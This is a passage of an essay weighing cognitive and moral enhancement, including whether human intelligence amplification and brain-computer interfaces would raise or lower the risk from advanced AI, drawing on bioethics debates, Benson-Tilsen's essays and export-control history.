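Cognitive enhancement raises the number of people with the means to cause a catastrophe, and moral enhancement lowers the chance that each of them will use those means. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people have the means and each has a one in ten million chance of using them. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 10%. If ten million people have the means, it rises to 63%, and halving each person's chance of using them only lowers it to 39%. To keep the risk low, moral enhancement would therefore have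 to work extremely well, or the number of people with the means would have to stay small.

### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Persson and Savulescu's example for step 1 was the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, in which one man killed 32 people. They said it is almost never possible to save 32 lives as quickly. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris called this claim "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger helped overpower a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Vaccination, which eradicated smallpox, has saved far more lives.

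In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) replied that such rescues depend on rare circumstances. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever be in a position to save as many. They also compared a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed. A killer therefore takes away a person's whole future, while a rescuer secures only one of the many things that future depends on.

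They have the stronger argument about individuals acting alone. But societies rely on health services, police forces and laboratories to save lives every day, not on lucky rescuers, and cognitive enhancement would improve those institutions too. Whether people end up safer depends on the offence-defence balance, which step 1 does not settle. In 2011 Persson and Savulescu gave Ebola as an example of a disease with no practical vaccine. Regulators approved one in 2019, but in the meantime an epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa.

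Harris also objected that malice is not the only danger. He cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu accepted this. They had claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary to remove the danger, not sufficient.

That concession matters a lot for AI, which they list among the technologies that could destroy life on Earth. Better morals might stop a terrorist from using an AI system to design a virus. But a company with altruistic staff could still lose control of a system it believed was safe because they didn't understand it well enough, and cognitive enhancement might help them understand it.

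### Would it help to know better?

Harris thinks the most reliable forms of moral enhancement are upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking. Racism, for example, usually rests on false beliefs that people can correct. A drug that dulled strong aversions might also dull the ones that morality depends on, such as horror at torture. Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps against racism but think some hostility to outsiders would remain. They point out that Harris himself says people are bad at doing what they know they should, and they doubt that more knowledge would change that.

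Harris also fears that moral enhancement would threaten freedom. Taking a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, he argues that there is no virtue in being good unless people are free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement is compatible with freedom on either of two views. If people can be free even when causes fully determine what they do, moral enhancement only makes those causes lead to good actions more often. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines people's choices, moral enhancement can't fully determine them either. This is a good reply to the idea that enhanced people would be robots, but it does much less to settle whether a state may force treatment on people who refuse it, which is a more pressing question for a scheme meant to be compulsory.

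*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) defends a more drastic thought experiment, the God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the morally atrocious ones. The paper argues that people would keep extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies the freedom lost.

Nobody has anything close to a treatment of this kind. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes from experiments that stimulation is unlikely to make people morally better in general and would more probably change only some moral decisions. Step 4 is therefore not in dispute.

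### The costs of waiting

Harris read Persson and Savulescu as recommending that cognitive enhancement wait for moral enhancement, and objected that people would meanwhile die of diseases that faster science could have cured. They denied recommending this. They had said that progress was worse in one respect, not overall, and they asked why society could not pursue both kinds of enhancement. Harris's reading was understandable, because they did say in their 2008 article that there was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future. But they had left open whether other reasons outweighed it.

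Elizabeth Fenton argues in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* that biological moral enhancement would need major scientific advances, and that cognitive enhancement is one way to get them. Slowing science to avoid the danger would therefore also delay moral enhancement, the proposed remedy.

Fenton also disputed how Persson and Savulescu had weighed the risk. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 2% chance of a small gain and a 1% chance of losing everything, and thought it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton answered that the gain is small only for people who already live well, and could be very large for someone with a serious disease or a failing crop. She added that staying out of the lottery isn't safe, because unenhanced scientists might fail to stop climate change or some other threat to survival.

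Persson and Savulescu replied that even slight risks of a major catastrophe deserve special weight. That principle is reasonable, but it applies both to catastrophes that enhancement might prevent and to those it might cause, so it gives no reason to weigh one kind more heavily than the other.

### Are intelligence and morality separate?

The argument assumes that a treatment could improve thinking without improving morals. Carter and Gordon reject that assumption in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. They say that cognitive enhancement properly aims at thinking well, which includes wisdom as well as knowledge. Derek, in one of their examples, memorises sports statistics until he can no longer manage his friendships or daily decisions. He knows more than most people, but his mental life has gone badly. Since wisdom involves knowing how to live well, and many philosophers think a wise person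 cannot be wicked, making people wiser also makes them morally better. Moral emotions also involve thinking. To feel grateful, for instance, a person has to judge that someone has done them a favour.

This account better describes what enhancers should aim at than what they will achieve. A pill that improves memory might produce many clever but wicked people, whatever its makers intended. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* (Pavarini, McKeown and Singh, 2018) argues that cognitive and moral enhancement partly overlap in practice, since a better attention span can improve moral behaviour. But because the overlap is only partial, a person can still be both clever and wicked.

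Carter and Gordon's practical advice still holds despite this objection. They would ask how well an enhancement works, how it would change the way people treat one another, and whether it would make destructive technology more likely, instead of asking whether it is cognitive or moral.

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, suggest giving cognitive enhancement first to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once these researchers had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, other people could have cognitive enhancement if they accepted moral enhancement too. An equivalent for AI would give cognitive enhancement to alignment researchers first. That might work with a prescription drug, though a researcher can change jobs, but it can't work with a genetic change made before birth, because nobody knows what career the child will choose.

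### The case for and against in AI

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on *human intelligence amplification* (HIA), has written two essays on whether it would raise or lower the risk that AI destroys humanity. *HIA and X-risk part 1* gives his reasons for thinking it would help. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every way he could think of that it might hurt, including some he does not believe. He has in mind large gains, perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, in living people or in those not yet born. He assumes access would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

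He assumes that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone unless someone solves alignment first, and that alignment is extremely hard. Someone who thinks today's researchers will probably solve it has much less to gain from intelligence amplification.

He mainly hopes that more intelligent people would have better ideas. He thinks alignment has to work the first time, so researchers have to understand the problem in advance instead of relying on trial and error. Someone who only wants to build a powerful system can fail repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Extra intelligence should therefore help alignment researchers more.

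He worries mainly that some capabilities research also depends on difficult ideas. He distinguishes "Red" research, which applies proven methods on a huge scale, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Red research needs large data centres that governments can find and regulate. A few gifted people with ordinary computers can do Blue research, and amplification would probably speed up Blue research more than Red.

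Alignment research may also benefit less from the extra talent than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments in parallel, quickly see what works and combine the results. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment researchers get less feedback and have to understand many earlier failures before they can contribute. On this view, they also need patience and a willingness to find flaws in their own reasoning, and these traits correlate less with IQ than technical skill does.

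The other mechanisms depend on who becomes more intelligent as well as on what they do.

| What more intelligent people might bring | Effect on AI risk | What this assumes about them |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas for alignment | Lower | Enough of them choose alignment, and it needs their rare ability |
| New ways to build AI | Higher | They follow the interests and salaries that draw gifted people to AI now |
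| Developers who see the danger | Lower | They lead AI companies or influence those who do, and act on what they see |
| Cures and other benefits without AI | Lower | Many people are enhanced, and they work in many fields |
| AI research that outruns regulation | Higher | AI researchers are enhanced while most voters and officials are not |
| Recklessness or overconfidence | Higher | The first people to use a risky technology are less cautious than average |

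Benson-Tilsen also offers a general argument, the *reversal test*, from work by Nick Bostrom. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then raising it would probably help. Someone who thinks alignment needs time more than brilliance could consistently reject the first premise, because less gifted engineers would take longer to build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen's second essay adds that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, which is a reason the present level might be better than slightly higher or lower ones.

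### What would they choose to work on?

Whether more intelligent people would make AI safer may depend largely on which careers they choose. By Steiner's rough count, there are 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment researchers. If 10,000 enhanced people joined the field tomorrow in the same proportions, only ten would work on alignment. If each contributed as much as an average researcher, both kinds of research would speed up by about 3%. In the earlier invented example, where alignment would be ready in 20 years and dangerous AI in 15, alignment would still be ready 4.8 years after dangerous AI.

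If 1% of the newcomers chose alignment instead of 0.1%, 100 of them would work on it. Alignment would be ready in 15 years, and dangerous AI would arrive in about 14.5. If 2% chose it, alignment would be ready two and a half years before dangerous AI arrived. So few people work on alignment that a slight change in what gifted people want to do could matter more than how gifted they are.

The result also depends on whether alignment needs exceptional people or just more capable ones. Suppose a method raised the average IQ of a million people from 100 to 110 and left the standard deviation at 15. If scores follow a bell curve, the number of people above 130 would rise fourfold, from about 23,000 to 91,000, while the number above 160 would rise more than thirteenfold, from about 32 to 430. If only people above 160 can make progress on alignment, but 130 is enough for most capabilities research,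 even a modest general increase would favour alignment. However, the bell curve is a poor guide to such rare scores, and nobody has shown that the two fields differ in this way.

A commenter on the second essay doubted that a lack of intelligence was the problem. Assuming their own IQ was 145, they estimated that about 11 million people scored higher and that almost none of them were trying to reduce the risk from AI. Another commenter pointed out that this estimate assumed a worldwide average IQ of 100, which is probably too high. An average of 90 gives about one million people, which is still thousands of times the number of alignment researchers. The first commenter concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with *strategic competence*, the ability to recognise which problems matter most. If so, more intelligent people could create new dangers faster than they noticed them.

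Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking about this. He expected to conclude that amplification was valuable anyway, but that influencing other traits and giving gifted children a good intellectual environment would also be very valuable. The observation is good evidence against expecting gifted people to take up alignment work without help. It is weaker evidence about whether those who did would succeed, because so few have tried.

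Benson-Tilsen hopes that more intelligent AI developers would see that they were building something that could kill them. This hope resembles Harris's hope that education can defeat racism, and both face the objection that people often fail to act on what they know. The objection is weaker here because a developer who expects to die along with everyone else needs only a firm belief in the danger to stop, not altruism. Competition is the more serious obstacle, since a developer may be convinced of the danger and still think that a rival will build the system anyway.

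### Would they arrive in time?

A child born today would not do research for about twenty years. One commenter expected AI as capable as people within 5 to 20 years and far more capable systems within another ten. They guessed that greatly increasing human intelligence would take about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to grow up healthy before anyone attempted larger changes.

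Benson-Tilsen replied that AI might take much longer than that and genetic methods might take less time. He thought it plausible that researchers with $200 million to $1 billion could develop strong methods within 5 to 10 years. They would make eggs or sperm from other cells, a technique that works in mice, and combine this with repeated gene editing or selection. The children would then have to grow up, so the first would start research in about 25 to 30 years.

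Suppose that dangerous AI has the same chance, h, of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has not arrived after T years is

(1 − h)ᵀ

A method that takes 30 years has a 40% chance of being in time if h is 3%, but only a 4% chance if h is 10%. Benson-Tilsen argues that speeding up amplification is still worthwhile, and the formula partly supports him. Shortening the method to 25 years would raise its chance of being in time to 47% if h is 3%, and to 7% if h is 10%.

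The timing objection therefore doesn't refute the proposal, but it means that genetic amplification depends on slow AI progress or a long pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, recommends amplification for a world that has already delayed its development. Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research by August 2026, so without such a delay, AI seems unlikely to progress slowly enough for a child born now to grow up and contribute.

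The same objection applies to most of the harms, since people who are still at school when dangerous AI arrives will not have helped to build it. One harm could come sooner, because AI companies or governments might rush AI development for fear that enhanced people would later replace or restrain them. There is little sign of this so far.

Companies already sell genetic tests for choosing among embryos, but Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten would gain only about 2.5 IQ points, and the child would still have to grow up. Methods for adults would avoid that wait, but those available now do little. In a 2020 review of experiments on healthy adults, Roberts and colleagues found that modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved performance on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations on average, which would be about two points on an IQ scale. Benson-Tilsen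 mentions brain implants and signalling molecules (chemicals that affect how brain cells behave) as methods that could in theory be much faster.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A *brain-computer interface* records activity in the brain and turns it into commands for a machine. Some read signals through the scalp, while more precise ones use electrodes that surgeons place on or in the brain.

Brain-computer interfaces have mainly helped people with paralysis. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of ALS produce 62 words a minute on a screen, with about one word in four wrong. A year later, a team at the University of California, Davis reported 97.5% accuracy for a man with the same disease. These are large gains for people who cannot otherwise communicate, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so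 a healthy researcher would still communicate faster by talking.

Even a perfect version might not help such a researcher much, because Amdahl's law limits the benefit here, as it did with AI tools. If getting words onto a screen takes a tenth of a researcher's time, an interface that did it instantly would make the research only about 11% faster.

To make someone more intelligent, a device would have to improve the thinking itself. In 2018 Hampson and colleagues came closer to this by stimulating a part of the brain involved in memory with patterns recorded from each patient's own brain. Scores on memory tests rose by about 35%. But the patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, and already had electrodes in place for medical reasons, so the experiment does not show that healthy people would benefit, or that any benefit would justify surgery.

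Armed forces are interested in the same devices, and in 2025 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research described their military uses. American programmes are among the best documented. In research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a paralysed volunteer used an implant to fly a simulated fighter aircraft. In 2019 DARPA funded six teams to develop interfaces that able-bodied service members could use without surgery. Possible applications included controlling drones.

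In 2018 the US Commerce Department included brain-computer interfaces in a list of emerging technologies it might control, and in 2021 it asked the public whether exports needed a licence. One difficulty is that a rule based on technical performance could cover both an implant for a paralysed patient and a headset for a drone pilot. By the end of 2024 the department had not introduced a control specific to the devices, but it had restricted exports to particular customers. In December 2021 it did so for China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry".

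An implant that lets a patient type and a pilot steer a drone is clearly dual-use in the military sense. An official can establish that without knowing anything about alignment research, but the label doesn't show whether the implant would make an AI catastrophe more or less likely. A device that only helps people type probably has almost no effect on that risk, while one that greatly improved reasoning could greatly raise or lower it, depending on whether alignment researchers used it before, after or alongside everyone else.

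A better way of teaching mathematics could matter as much for AI risk, and no export official would look at it twice.

### Could brain research improve AI?

Research on the brain might also speed up AI without enhancing anyone's intelligence. Engineers have borrowed from such research before. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognition system on discoveries about vision in cats, and its layered design was a forerunner of the networks that transformed computer vision in the 2010s. Researchers who recorded far more brain activity to build a better implant might discover something about how people learn from so few examples, which AI developers want to know.

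Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to expect discoveries in neuroscience to help AI capabilities more than alignment. Neuroscience may supply a useful piece of an algorithm that can be used in almost any kind of artificial mind, but making a mind that reliably shares human aims requires many pieces to fit together in a particular way. The argument is plausible for research on learning or memory. It is less convincing for research on how people come to care about one another, which might help alignment more than capabilities.

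The size of the effect is uncertain too. Most of the recent progress in language models has come from more computing power, more data and better training. Ideas have also moved from AI to neuroscience, as in the 1990s, when neuroscientists used a learning method from AI to explain dopamine signals in the brain. An implant company that publishes its recordings might therefore help AI developers a great deal or hardly at all, and the implant's export classification would be the same in either case.
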